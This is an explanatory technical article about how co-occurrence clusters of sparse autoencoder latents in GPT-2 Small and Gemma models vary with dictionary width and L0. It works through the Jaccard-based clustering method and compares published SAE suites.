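# How co-occurrence clusters of sparse autoencoder latents change with dictionary width and sparsity

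## What are co-occurrence clusters, and what do width and L0 control?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each latent would match one concept, such as "a day of the week", and activate independently of the others. In practice, some latents activate together far more often than chance would produce, and a group of latents linked in this way is called a co-occurrence cluster. A dictionary and its clusters depend heavily on two settings, width (the number of latents in the dictionary) and L0 (the average number of latents active at once).

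### What an SAE computes

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-2 Small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. The individual numbers are usually hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them must overlap. Reading along one direction then picks up interference from the others, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and the interference stays small only while few concepts are present at a time. An SAE relies on this sparsity to try to undo the overlap.

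Write $x$ for the activation vector on one token. The encoder turns it into a list of $N$ activation strengths, one per latent:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ scores how well $x$ matches one latent, $b_{enc}$ shifts the scores, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets most of them to exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from whatever survived:

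$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the column of $W_{dec}$ that belongs to latent $i$. Each latent therefore has a strength on each token and a fixed direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Earlier work used "feature" both for these entries and for the concepts inside the model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, reserve "latent" for the SAE's entries. The distinction is useful because it is uncertain whether latents correspond to the model's concepts.

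Two activation functions matter for the dictionaries discussed here. The ReLU keeps positive scores and zeroes the rest, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$ and zeroes everything below it:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \text{ if } z > \theta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

With a threshold of 2, a score of 1.5 becomes 0 and a score of 3.1 stays 3.1. A ReLU would leave both unchanged.

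Training adjusts all of these weights to lower a loss with two terms, a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. ReLU dictionaries typically use

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where the sum of strengths is the L1 norm of $f(x)$ (ReLU strengths are never negative). Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries use

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

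where $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is simply the number of non-zero entries. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate: raise it, and training settles on fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

The L1 penalty is the same for one latent at strength 10 as for ten latents at strength 1, so it limits the number of active latents only indirectly. It also reduces the strengths of latents that should be active. The L0 penalty is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. However, the gradient of a count is zero almost everywhere, so Lieberum and colleagues have to use an approximate gradient to train the thresholds.

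Neither formula refers to pairs of latents, so if latents end up firing independently of one another, that is a by-product of training.

### Width and L0 are separate settings

Researchers choose the width $N$, the number of latents in the dictionary, before training the SAE. L0 is the mean number of latents active per token, $\mathbb{E}_x \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, and a lower L0 means a sparser code. With the losses above, L0 results from training, and researchers adjust it indirectly by changing $\lambda$.

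Take two made-up dictionaries, one with 4 latents and one with 8, and run both on the same four tokens: "Monday", "Friday" and "March", each of which follows the word "last", and a comma. The narrow dictionary has latents for "day", "month", "after 'last'" and "punctuation". The wide one has "Monday", "Friday", "March", "June", "after 'last'", "comma", "full stop" and "digit". Train each with a weak penalty and again with a strong one, and suppose these latents fire:

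| Token | 4 latents, weak penalty | 4 latents, strong penalty | 8 latents, weak penalty | 8 latents, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | day, after "last" | day | Monday, after "last" | Monday |
| Friday | day, after "last" | day | Friday, after "last" | Friday |
| March | month, after "last" | month | March, after "last" | March |
| , | punctuation | punctuation | comma | comma |
| **L0** | 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
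| **Share of dictionary active** | 44% | 25% | 22% | 12.5% |

Doubling the width leaves L0 at 1.75 but halves the share of the dictionary in use on any one token, which is L0 divided by $N$. Strengthening the penalty lowers L0 to 1 at either width, but the reconstruction then loses the information that "last" came before.

The example also includes a small case of feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one latent in a narrow dictionary. Here, "Monday" and "Friday" replace "day". Lieberum and colleagues note that wider SAEs learn more directions and reconstruct better at a given level of sparsity, but they take splitting as a sign that the extra capacity doesn't always go towards covering more concepts. According to Shi and colleagues, an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while dividing one of the network's features among several latents.

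### Why it matters whether latents fire together

Two latents co-occur on a token when both are active there. Some co-occurrence happens by chance. If one latent fires on 1 token in 100 and another fires independently on 1 in 50, they will co-occur on about 1 token in 5,000, or 200 times in a million tokens. If they co-occur 5,000 times in a million tokens, their activations are related. To find clusters, researchers link latents that co-occur, score each link by how much the two sets of tokens overlap (the Jaccard similarity), and delete the links that score below a cut-off. Two or more latents that are still connected form a cluster, and a latent with no links left is isolated. In one GPT-2 Small dictionary, for example, the latents for the seven days of the week form a cluster with an eighth latent.

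The hope that latents would be independent comes from the original reason for building SAEs. Bricken and colleagues observe that the space of internal states grows exponentially with the size of the model, so nobody can search it or list its contents. They see no way around this unless the space breaks up into independent components, "each of which we can understand on its own". If a dictionary provided such components, an interpreter would need only one description per latent. But if a latent's meaning depends on which others are active, the descriptions also have to cover combinations, and a dictionary of 49,152 latents has about 1.2 billion pairs alone.

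The days of the week show how labelling latents one at a time can mislead in a real dictionary. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, whose study of GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B is the main source on these clusters, found a cluster of eight day-of-the-week latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small. Seven of them correspond to one day each. The eighth fires mostly on "Tuesday", so by itself it looks like a second "Tuesday" latent. Comparing it with the other seven shows that it marks a missing space, firing about as strongly as the day's own latent when the token has no space in front of it. The label "Tuesday" would not explain why it also fires on "Friday". The same pattern appears for months, where a shared latent also marks the missing space, and for British and American spelling.

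This does less damage than it could. The seven day latents mean what they appear to mean, and Clarke and colleagues report that latents inside clusters mostly remain interpretable individually. The problem is latents like the eighth one, which an interpreter can't identify by their appearance.

Perfect independence between latents would also be a strange target, because the concepts in text are themselves correlated. Tokens that mention Paris tend to appear in passages about France, so a dictionary with one clean latent for each would still show the two firing together. A count of clusters therefore mixes those that come from real correlations between concepts with those that come from how the dictionary divided concepts into latents.

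### The dictionaries people compare

Comparing widths needs dictionaries that share a model, a layer and a training recipe. Three public suites supply them.

Joseph Bloom, a co-author of the cluster study, trained the GPT-2 Small suite and published the training record as jbloom, in *Jbloom's workspace*. The dictionaries read the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, at the input to layer 8. That vector has 768 numbers. The narrowest dictionary also has 768 latents, and each later one doubles the last. Neuronpedia's *8-RES_FS768-JB*, the public page for the narrowest, lists a ReLU activation function. All of them saw 300 million tokens of web text under the same L1 coefficient, 0.00008. Clarke and colleagues use the seven widths up to 49,152; the log also has an eighth run at 98,304. These are the final logged values:

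| Width | Reconstruction error | Share of GPT-2's loss recovered | Sum of latent strengths per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.0250 | 0.896 | 158 |
| 1,536 | 0.0206 | 0.932 | 170 |
| 3,072 | 0.0170 | 0.953 | 167 |
| 6,144 | 0.0148 | 0.966 | 162 |
| 12,288 | 0.0127 | 0.973 | 152 |
| 24,576 | 0.0113 | 0.978 | 143 |
| 49,152 | 0.0100 | 0.979 | 143 |
| 98,304 | 0.0094 | 0.982 | 146 |

The third column measures how well GPT-2 still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, where 1 means it predicts just as well. Wider dictionaries score higher, but with diminishing gains. The L1 penalty applies to the quantity in the last column, which hardly changes as the width grows 128-fold, since a dictionary with far more latents doesn't use them all at once.

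Bloom held the penalty coefficient, rather than L0, fixed across widths. Clarke and colleagues found that the number of active latents per token rises with width before levelling off at around 30 (for GPT-2 Small they generally ignore activations weaker than 1.5, to cut noise). Both width and L0 therefore differ between the narrow and wide ends of this suite, and one dictionary per width is not enough to separate their effects.

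Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, comes closer to a full grid of widths and L0 values. It covers the Gemma 2 models, and its dictionaries use the JumpReLU activation. In the 2B model, all 26 layers have dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents. For studying feature splitting, layer 12 has every doubling from 16,384 to 524,288. Layers 5, 12 and 19 also have dictionaries of about a million latents. Each width comes in several versions with different L0. At layer 12, the versions with 16,384 latents range in L0 from 22 to 445, and the default, which most people load, has an L0 of about 80. The file listing in Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* shows six versions with about a million latents at the same layer, with L0 values of 19, 26, 58, 73, 107 and 207.

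The ladder matches the coefficient $\lambda$ between widths, as Bloom's suite does, so anyone who wants equal L0 has to pick the versions with the closest L0 by hand. The million-latent dictionaries used a different range of $\lambda$ and are not part of the ladder. The amount of training data also grows with width, from 4 billion tokens for the narrowest dictionaries to 8 billion for those in between and 16 billion for the million-latent ones.

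The successor suite lets its makers set L0 themselves. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, cover the newer Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and replace the plain count in the loss with a penalty around a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda \, \frac{2}{L_0^\star} \left( \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L_0^\star \right)^2$$

With a target of 50, a token with 40 or 60 active latents incurs a penalty of $4\lambda$, so training pulls towards the target from both sides, whatever the width. Every layer has dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 256,000 latents with targets of 10 and 100. Four layers in each model have a fuller set, with widths of 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million (the last for the residual stream only) and targets of 10, 50 and 150. Google's model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, groups the L0 values into small (10 to 20), medium (30 to 60) and large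 (60 to 150), and generally recommends medium L0 with a width of 64,000 or 256,000.

Researchers already use the suite to check whether a result holds when width changes. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning, repeating the comparison with dictionaries of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents, all at medium L0. In the new suite, McDougall and colleagues also added a penalty on latents that fire very often and trained nested portions of each dictionary to work as dictionaries on their own. Either change could affect which latents fire together, so a difference between the two Gemma suites need not come from width or L0.

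Even with these flaws, the suites let people test whether latents are independent components, as hoped. Anyone can count the clusters in a narrow and a wide dictionary from the same layer and see whether latents become more independent as dictionaries grow.

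## How are clusters extracted so that dictionaries can be compared?

Counting clusters requires deciding when a latent counts as active and how much two latents must overlap to count as linked. A comparison between dictionaries is fair only if those decisions stay the same. The main results on width and L0 come from a procedure that Clarke and colleagues published in December 2024.

### Recording which latents fire

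Clarke and colleagues run text from the SAE's training data through the dictionary in batches of 4,096 tokens and record which latents are active on each token. Their GPT-2 Small sample has 2.048 million tokens, or 500 batches. They compare widths at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

In GPT-2, a latent generally counts as active only when its activation is above 1.5, while Gemma Scope's latents already have learned JumpReLU thresholds. "Active" therefore means slightly different things in the two models, so comparisons within one model are safer than comparisons between models. Even within GPT-2, a fixed threshold of 1.5 could remove more activations at some widths than at others if typical activation strength changes with width.

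The remaining clustering steps use only the set of latents active on each token, not their activation strengths, so a latent at 1.6 counts the same as one at 40. The next step counts the tokens on which both latents in each pair are active. Even the 768-latent dictionary has 294,528 pairs.

### Why raw counts mislead

Ranking pairs of latents by raw co-occurrence count fails to find related latents, because some latents fire on so many tokens that they often co-occur with unrelated ones. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) reports that a substantial fraction of latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens.

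Two unrelated latents that each fire on half of the 2.048 million tokens will co-occur on about 512,000 tokens by chance. Two rare latents that fire on 400 tokens each and share 300 of them are obviously related, but the unrelated pair's raw co-occurrence count is about 1,700 times higher.

In any data where some items are very common, raw co-occurrence counts favor pairs that include those items. R-universe's *Co-occurrence Networks with IMDB Movie Data* counts how often genres appear together across 1,000 films. The most frequent pairs are Comedy and Drama (159 films) and Drama and Romance (131), mainly because Drama is the most common genre. Dividing each count by the number of films in at least one of the two genres ranks rarer pairs with a tighter association higher, such as Adventure and Animation.

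Clarke and colleagues make the same correction with the Jaccard similarity. Let $n_i$ be the number of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, and $n_{ij}$ the number on which $i$ and $j$ both fire. Then

$$J_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}$$

The denominator is the number of tokens on which at least one of the two latents fires. The subtraction is needed because $n_i + n_j$ counts the shared tokens twice. The score runs from 0, for latents that never fire on the same token, to 1, for latents that always fire together. The rare pair above scores 300/500, or 0.6, and the dense pair scores about 0.33.

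That 0.33 is still a lot for two unrelated latents. If latents fire independently at rates $p_i$ and $p_j$, their Jaccard similarity will be about

$$\frac{p_i p_j}{p_i + p_j - p_i p_j}$$

which is 0.005 when both rates are 1% but 0.33 when both are 50%. Jaccard similarity makes dense latents much less of a problem without removing chance from the score.

For a direct comparison with chance, Clarke and colleagues use a separate quantity, the expected co-occurrence:

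$$\mathbb{E}[\text{co-occurrence}(i,j)] = p_i \, p_j$$

This is a rate per token, so over $T$ tokens the expected count is $T p_i p_j$. For the rare pair, the expected count is 0.08 tokens and the observed count is 300. They compare observed and expected rates across whole dictionaries to see how far latents are from firing independently, but they build the clusters from Jaccard similarity alone.

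The two measures can disagree about the same pair. For example, a latent for commas might fire on 5% of tokens, and another for commas inside dates on 0.5%, always alongside the general one. They co-occur 20 times as often as chance predicts, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1, because it can never exceed the smaller firing rate divided by the larger. Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity partly to discount overlaps that arise only because one latent's tokens include all of another's. However, this can make a general latent and its own special cases look nearly unrelated, and people studying how dictionaries split concepts would want to see that relationship.

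Clusters also show only positive dependence between latents. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, as if the SAE had used two latents for the two ends of one line. Such latents should rarely be active together. Two independent latents that each fire on 40% of tokens would co-occur on 16%, but for an opposite pair the real figure may be close to zero. Their Jaccard similarity would then also be close to zero, so they would get no link despite their strong dependence. Clarke and colleagues do find many latents that co-occur less than expected, but this shows up in their comparison with the expected rate, not in their clusters.

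### Choosing the cut-off

After the Jaccard step, every pair of latents that has ever co-occurred has a link with a score, and most of the scores are tiny. In GPT-2 Small, this leaves many latents with a very large number of weak links. Among the latents with the most links, Clarke and colleagues found directions close to the ones GPT-2 uses to encode a token's position in the text. That makes sense, because a latent that tracks position can fire whatever the text is about, and so can co-occur with latents of every kind. Sun and colleagues also found position-tracking latents among the dense ones in Gemma 2 2B.

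With all these links in place, much of the dictionary would form one enormous group. Clarke and colleagues therefore delete links weaker than a cut-off, which they choose by binary search so that the largest remaining group has at most 200 latents. For example, the search might start at 0.5. If the largest group has more than 200 latents, the next cut-off is higher; otherwise it is lower, and the remaining range halves each time. This works because raising the cut-off only deletes links, so groups can split but never merge. The search converges on the lowest cut-off that meets the limit.

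The cut-off therefore differs between dictionaries, so a link in one may indicate a stronger overlap than a link in another. The limit is also 200 for both a dictionary of 768 latents and one of 49,152, which can bias a comparison between them.

The remaining graph splits into clusters and isolated latents. Two latents belong to the same cluster if any chain of links joins them, so they need not be linked directly. In the day-of-the-week cluster, for example, "Monday" and "Friday" have no reason to co-occur, but both link to the eighth latent, the one for a missing space. Without that latent, the cluster would probably split into seven isolated latents.

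An isolated latent can also be close in meaning to the latents in a cluster. The GPT-2 cluster for months lacks the latent for May, which is in the dictionary but isolated. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, a cluster covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one". To check whether their method had missed a latent for "one", Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best picks out number words, and looked for latents with similar directions. The closest match was a latent that fires most strongly on "one", and it hardly ever co-occurred with the other number latents, so the clustering was right to leave it out.

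Gemma needed one more adjustment because each text begins with a special marker token, and many latents were active together on it. Suppose a sample contains 2,000 texts, and 300 latents each fire on every opening marker and on 500 other tokens that they don't share. Any two of them have a Jaccard similarity of 2,000/3,000, or 0.67. The 300 latents form a single group that exceeds the size limit, so the search has to raise the cut-off above 0.67, which also removes every genuine link below that value. The rare pair from earlier, with a similarity of 0.6, would become two isolated latents.

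This is roughly what happened with Gemma, where the search settled on a very high cut-off. Clarke and colleagues therefore leave out special tokens (beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding markers) when they count how often Gemma's latents fire and co-occur. GPT-2 Small didn't have the problem because its SAEs were trained without the beginning-of-text marker.

Clarke and colleagues use two further stages to interpret the clusters rather than count them. They collect text that activates a cluster, then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the latents' activation strengths vary most. When plotted along these directions, the days of the week form a ring in calendar order.

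### Six latents worked by hand

The whole procedure fits on a small example. Take 20 tokens and six latents, A to F, where A is dense:

| Latent | Fires on tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–16 | 16 |
| B | 1–6 | 6 |
| C | 1–4 | 4 |
| D | 4–7 | 4 |
| E | 15–18 | 4 |
| F | 17–19 | 3 |

Nothing fires on token 20. Six latents make 15 pairs, and eight of them meet at least once:

| Pair | Tokens with both | Expected if independent | Tokens with at least one | Jaccard similarity |
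|---|---|---|---|---|
| B–C | 4 | 1.2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| B–D | 3 | 1.2 | 7 | 0.43 |
| E–F | 2 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.40 |
| A–B | 6 | 4.8 | 16 | 0.375 |
| A–C | 4 | 3.2 | 16 | 0.25 |
| A–D | 4 | 3.2 | 16 | 0.25 |
| C–D | 1 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.14 |
| A–E | 2 | 3.2 | 18 | 0.11 |

For A and B, the expected count is 20 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 4.8, so their six shared tokens are only slightly more than expected by chance. A and E share fewer tokens than expected by chance, and so do A and F, which share none although their expected count is 2.4.

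This example has only six latents, so it uses a group-size limit of three instead of 200. With no cut-off, all six latents are in one group. The search first tries a cut-off of 0.5, which leaves only the B–C link and a largest group of two, so the cut-off can be lower. At 0.25, the links to A join A, B, C and D into a group of four, which is over the limit. Repeatedly halving the search range brings the cut-off to just above 0.375, the score of the A–B link, and leaves the links B–C, B–D and E–F.

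That gives two clusters, {B, C, D} and {E, F}, and one isolated latent, A. C and D are in the same cluster because both are linked to B, even though the link between them (0.14) was removed. A is isolated even though it is active whenever B, C or D is active.

With raw counts, the same procedure finds only one cluster. The highest count is 6, for A–B. Keeping links with a count of 4 would join A, B, C and D and break the limit, so only A–B can stay, leaving C, D, E and F isolated. The procedure would then keep a pair that co-occurs about as often as chance predicts and lose three pairs that co-occur at least 2.5 times as often as chance predicts.

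Raising the limit from three to four also changes the clusters, even though the latents are the same. The cut-off drops to just above 0.11, so A joins the cluster with B, C and D, and no latents are left isolated.

### Four numbers for comparing dictionaries

Lists of clusters are too long to compare by eye, so Clarke and colleagues summarize each dictionary with a few averages. Here, "group" means anything that remains after the cut-off, whether a cluster or a single isolated latent.

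| Quantity | Calculation | Six-latent example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean group size, with isolated latents | All latents ÷ all groups | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 |
| Mean group size, without isolated latents | Latents in clusters ÷ clusters | 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 |
| Clustered fraction | Latents in clusters ÷ all latents | 5 ÷ 6 = 83% |
| L0 counted over groups | Mean number of groups active per token | 28 ÷ 20 = 1.4 |

The two mean sizes can behave very differently. If $\phi$ is the clustered fraction and $s$ is the mean size without isolated latents, then the mean size with them is

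$$\frac{1}{1 - \phi\,(1 - 1/s)}$$

In the example this is 1/(1 − 0.83 × 0.6), which is 2, as it should be. If 10% of a dictionary's latents are in clusters that average five members, the mean size with isolated latents included is 1.09. Doubling the average cluster to ten members raises the mean only to 1.10, while doubling the clustered fraction to 20% raises it to 1.19. When most latents are isolated, the mean mainly reflects how many latents are in clusters and is a poor guide to how big the clusters are.

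A latent that never fires in the sample has no links, so it is isolated. Clarke and colleagues note that large dictionaries contain some latents that fire extremely rarely and may be dead. Counting these latents lowers the clustered fraction and the mean cluster size when isolated latents are included, even though they are not evidence that working latents have become independent.

L0 over groups treats a whole cluster as a unit, which is active on a token if any of its members is. In the example, the six latents fire 37 times over 20 tokens, so the ordinary L0 is 1.85. Counting groups, A is active on 16 tokens, {B, C, D} on 7 and {E, F} on 5, which gives 1.4. The gap between 1.85 and 1.4 comes from tokens on which several members of a cluster fire at once. If a real dictionary has almost no gap, the latents active on a typical token mostly come from different groups, even if the dictionary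 contains plenty of clusters. (Isolated latents have to count as groups of one here. Clarke and colleagues report that the two versions of L0 are close in Gemma, which would be hard to explain if the many isolated latents were missing from one of them.)

### Other ways to draw the links

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, build their graphs differently, to map the biology concepts in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents. They first filter out latents that aren't specific to biology, then record which of the rest are present in each sentence of a textbook. A latent is present if its strongest activation in the sentence exceeds a threshold set from that latent's own typical scores. They also use Jaccard similarity, but they keep each latent's strongest neighbours instead of applying one cut-off everywhere,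 and make the links run both ways. Because they count by sentence, two latents can be linked without ever firing on the same token, so the links lean towards shared topics. Each latent also keeps its best links however weak they are, so hardly any latent that co-occurs with another ends up isolated. This is convenient for a map, but it makes the clustered fraction useless for comparing dictionaries.

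Another option is to keep only links that are unlikely to be accidental. *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* tests this on Gemma 2 27B with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. It repeats the search for links on 30 random samples and again on shuffled data, in which any link is accidental. The search found 204,609 links at least once in the real data, against an expected 196,273 in the shuffled data, so a single appearance was almost no evidence of a real link. For links found at least twice, the figures were 57,047 and 1,981. These error rates don't carry over to Jaccard scores, because the method looks for links that hold after allowing for the other latents. But its cut-off has the same meaning in every dictionary, unlike a limit on group size.

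## What happens to clusters as the dictionary gets wider?

Clusters get smaller and contain a smaller share of the latents as the dictionary gets wider. Clarke and colleagues found this in both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, but they published the co-occurrence rates, cluster sizes and clustered fractions only as plots. The only value they state in words is about 30 active latents per token in the wider GPT-2 dictionaries. The direction of each trend is therefore clear but its steepness isn't, though anyone could recover the numbers by rerunning their public code.

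### The number of active latents levels off near 30

The number of latents active on a token limits how many pairs can co-occur there. Clarke and colleagues don't say at which width the rise in GPT-2 Small levels off near 30.

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, give figures for a very similar case. They trained their own dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, at the same widths as Bloom's suite:

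| Width | L0 | Share of dictionary active |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.6% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.4% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 0.71% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 0.36% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 0.17% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 0.086% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.045% |

L0 rises by about a fifth between 768 and 3,072 latents, then stays between 42.4 and 43.9 while the width grows another 32-fold. The plateau is higher than 30, which is unsurprising because these are different dictionaries and an ordinary L0 includes the weak activations that Clarke and colleagues' threshold removes. Since L0 levels off even without the threshold, the threshold probably doesn't cause the levelling off.

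In the GPT-2 comparison, width and L0 rise together among the narrow dictionaries, so either could cause a difference in clustering. The wide dictionaries are a fairer test of width because L0 hardly changes among them, although nobody held it fixed on purpose.

Among the narrower GPT-2 dictionaries, L0 rises with width, which probably works against the reported shrinking of clusters. When Clarke and colleagues compared Gemma dictionaries with different L0, the mean cluster size was larger where L0 was higher. If GPT-2's dictionaries behave the same way, the rise in L0 alone should have made clusters grow with width.

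The fixed threshold of 1.5 may contribute to the trend. In jbloom's published log, total activation strength per token is about a tenth lower with 49,152 latents than with 768, although more latents are active. The average active latent is therefore probably weaker in the wider dictionary, so the threshold would remove more activations. Clarke and colleagues don't report the size of this effect.

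For Gemma, Clarke and colleagues plot L0 against width too, but they describe a plateau only for GPT-2.

### Pairs co-occur less often, and fewer of them beat chance

In both models, pairs of latents co-occur less often with each increase in dictionary width. This alone is weak evidence of independence. If about 30 latents are active per token at every width, a wider dictionary has far more possible pairs but about the same number of co-occurrences per token, so the average pair must co-occur less often.

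If latents fired independently, the observed and expected co-occurrence rates would have the same distribution, apart from sampling noise. Clarke and colleagues found that the observed distribution is broader, with many pairs co-occurring much less often than expected and some more often. This holds for both the ReLU dictionaries of GPT-2 and the JumpReLU dictionaries of Gemma.

Pairs of latents that co-occur more often than expected become less common as the dictionary widens. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that finer-grained latents can fire more independently.

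"Less common" here seems to mean a smaller share of all pairs, since the plots show densities. Going from 768 latents to 49,152 multiplies the number of latents by 64 and the number of pairs by about 4,100. If the share of pairs above expectation fell 100-fold, the wide dictionary would still have about 41 times as many such pairs, but each latent would have on average only about 0.64 times as many above-chance partners. So a falling share doesn't show how the number of partners per latent changes unless we also know how far the share fell.

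The sample also provides less data per pair in the widest dictionaries. If exactly 30 latents fired on every token, the 2.048 million tokens would contain about 890 million pairwise co-occurrences, but the dictionary with 49,152 latents has about 1.2 billion pairs, so the average pair would co-occur less than once. Observed counts are whole numbers, so a pair with an expected count of 0.1 either never co-occurs or does so at least ten times as often as expected. The density plots start at one shared token, so they omit every pair that never co-occurs. Clarke and colleagues also point out that very rare and possibly dead latents produce spikes at the low end of the plots for large dictionaries. I'd therefore trust the shape of the distribution more in the narrow dictionaries than in the widest.

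Lieberum and colleagues show that most latents fire less often in wider dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family. They compare widths from 16,384 to 524,288 under one penalty coefficient. The lower firing rates reduce the expected co-occurrence of most pairs. But a group of extremely frequent latents remains at every width, and any two of these will overlap a great deal by chance.

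### Clusters shrink, and the clustered fraction stops falling

Mean group size falls with dictionary width in both models. Clarke and colleagues report that the fall is clearest when they exclude isolated latents, which suggests that the remaining clusters have fewer members in wider dictionaries.

The cap of 200 latents on the largest group could distort even this mean. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one cluster of 200 latents and 20 clusters of two, and a wide one has one cluster of 200 and 2,000 clusters of two. The mean cluster size would be 11.4 in the narrow dictionary and 2.1 in the wide one, although the clusters come in the same two sizes. A median, or the full list of sizes at each width, would show whether something like this happened.

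The clustered fraction also falls with width, then plateaus. The cap on cluster size could explain some of the early fall, since a single cluster of 200 is 26% of a dictionary with 768 latents but 0.4% of one with 49,152. It can't explain the plateau, because if one capped cluster made up most of the clustered latents, the fraction would keep halving each time the width doubled.

While the fraction of latents in clusters stays flat, the number of clustered latents grows in proportion to the dictionary's width. If the fraction levelled off at 10%, for example, there would be about 2,460 clustered latents at a width of 24,576 and about 4,920 at 49,152. The number of clusters would more than double, because the mean cluster size also shrinks.

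### Are clusters a feature of small dictionaries?

The project's descriptions of this result changed in emphasis over a few months. In *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, the abstract of an October 11 talk, Clarke (2024) wrote that "even in large SAEs, features co-occur more than chance", and added that co-occurrence is rarer in larger ones. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom reported more extensive co-occurrence in smaller SAEs in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, an application for funding to finish the project, written when they had studied only the GPT-2 dictionaries. By December, with Gemma added, Clarke and colleagues concluded that the decline with width suggests "a phenomenon of small SAEs with coarse-grained latents".

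The two statements are compatible if the second means that clustering is stronger in small dictionaries, but they conflict if it means that clustering goes away in large ones. The plateau counts against the latter reading because, over the widths where the fraction is flat, widening the dictionary no longer lowers a latent's chance of belonging to a cluster. In the discussion section of the December post, Clarke and colleagues are more careful and leave open whether the decline would continue until all latents are independent or whether some co-occurrence is unavoidable.

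The plateau is weaker support for the October statement than it looks, because the search for a cut-off would keep the strongest accidental overlaps even if the latents were independent. A clustered fraction above zero therefore doesn't prove that latents co-occur more often than chance. The comparison with expected rates is better evidence for that. In that comparison, above-chance pairs become less common as the dictionary gets wider, but they aren't reported to disappear.

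Two of the clearest clusters in GPT-2 Small also show that real clusters survive at a large width. Both come from the dictionary with 24,576 latents, 32 times as many as the activation vector has numbers. One has five latents that fire inside the web addresses of social media posts. Four of them respond to different parts of the address, and the fifth fires mostly on lower-case characters. The other has five latents for uses of the word "how", such as "how difficult this is" and "how did you meet?". Accidental overlaps would be unlikely to sort text this neatly, but two examples are too few to establish how common real clusters are.

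The plateau is also hard to interpret because dead latents count as isolated, and the widest dictionaries probably have the most of them. Among latents that fire, the clustered fraction could be flat at a higher level or even rising.

### Other measurements at several widths

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured co-activation at three dictionary sizes and found that clusters did not shrink as the dictionary got wider. They used embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts, where each embedding is a single vector that summarizes a whole abstract. Two latents co-occur if both are active on the same abstract. Their TopK dictionaries keep only the $k$ strongest activations and zero the rest, so $k$ sets L0 directly.

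They also link latents differently, dividing the number of shared abstracts by one latent's own count, dropping links below 0.1, and keeping the strongest links that join latents without forming loops. They call a general "parent" latent and its more specific "children" a feature family. Dividing by one latent's count keeps relationships that Jaccard similarity discounts. For example, the latent for commas inside dates would have a link of 1 to the general comma latent.

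| Abstracts | k | Width | Median family size | Co-occurrence inside families ÷ outside | Share of latents in clean families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 16 | 3,072 | 6 | 5.13 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 32 | 6,144 | 6 | 4.72 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 64 | 9,216 | 7 | 2.0 | 24% |
| Computer science | 16 | 3,072 | 5 | 8.35 | 23% |
| Computer science | 32 | 6,144 | 5 | 7.33 | 30% |
| Computer science | 64 | 9,216 | 7 | 1.78 | 41% |

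A family is "clean" if a language model's description of it accurately predicts which abstracts activate it. As the dictionary grows, the share of latents in clean families falls for astronomy but rises for computer science. Families are less distinct in the largest dictionaries, where latents in the same family co-occur only about twice as often as latents in different families.

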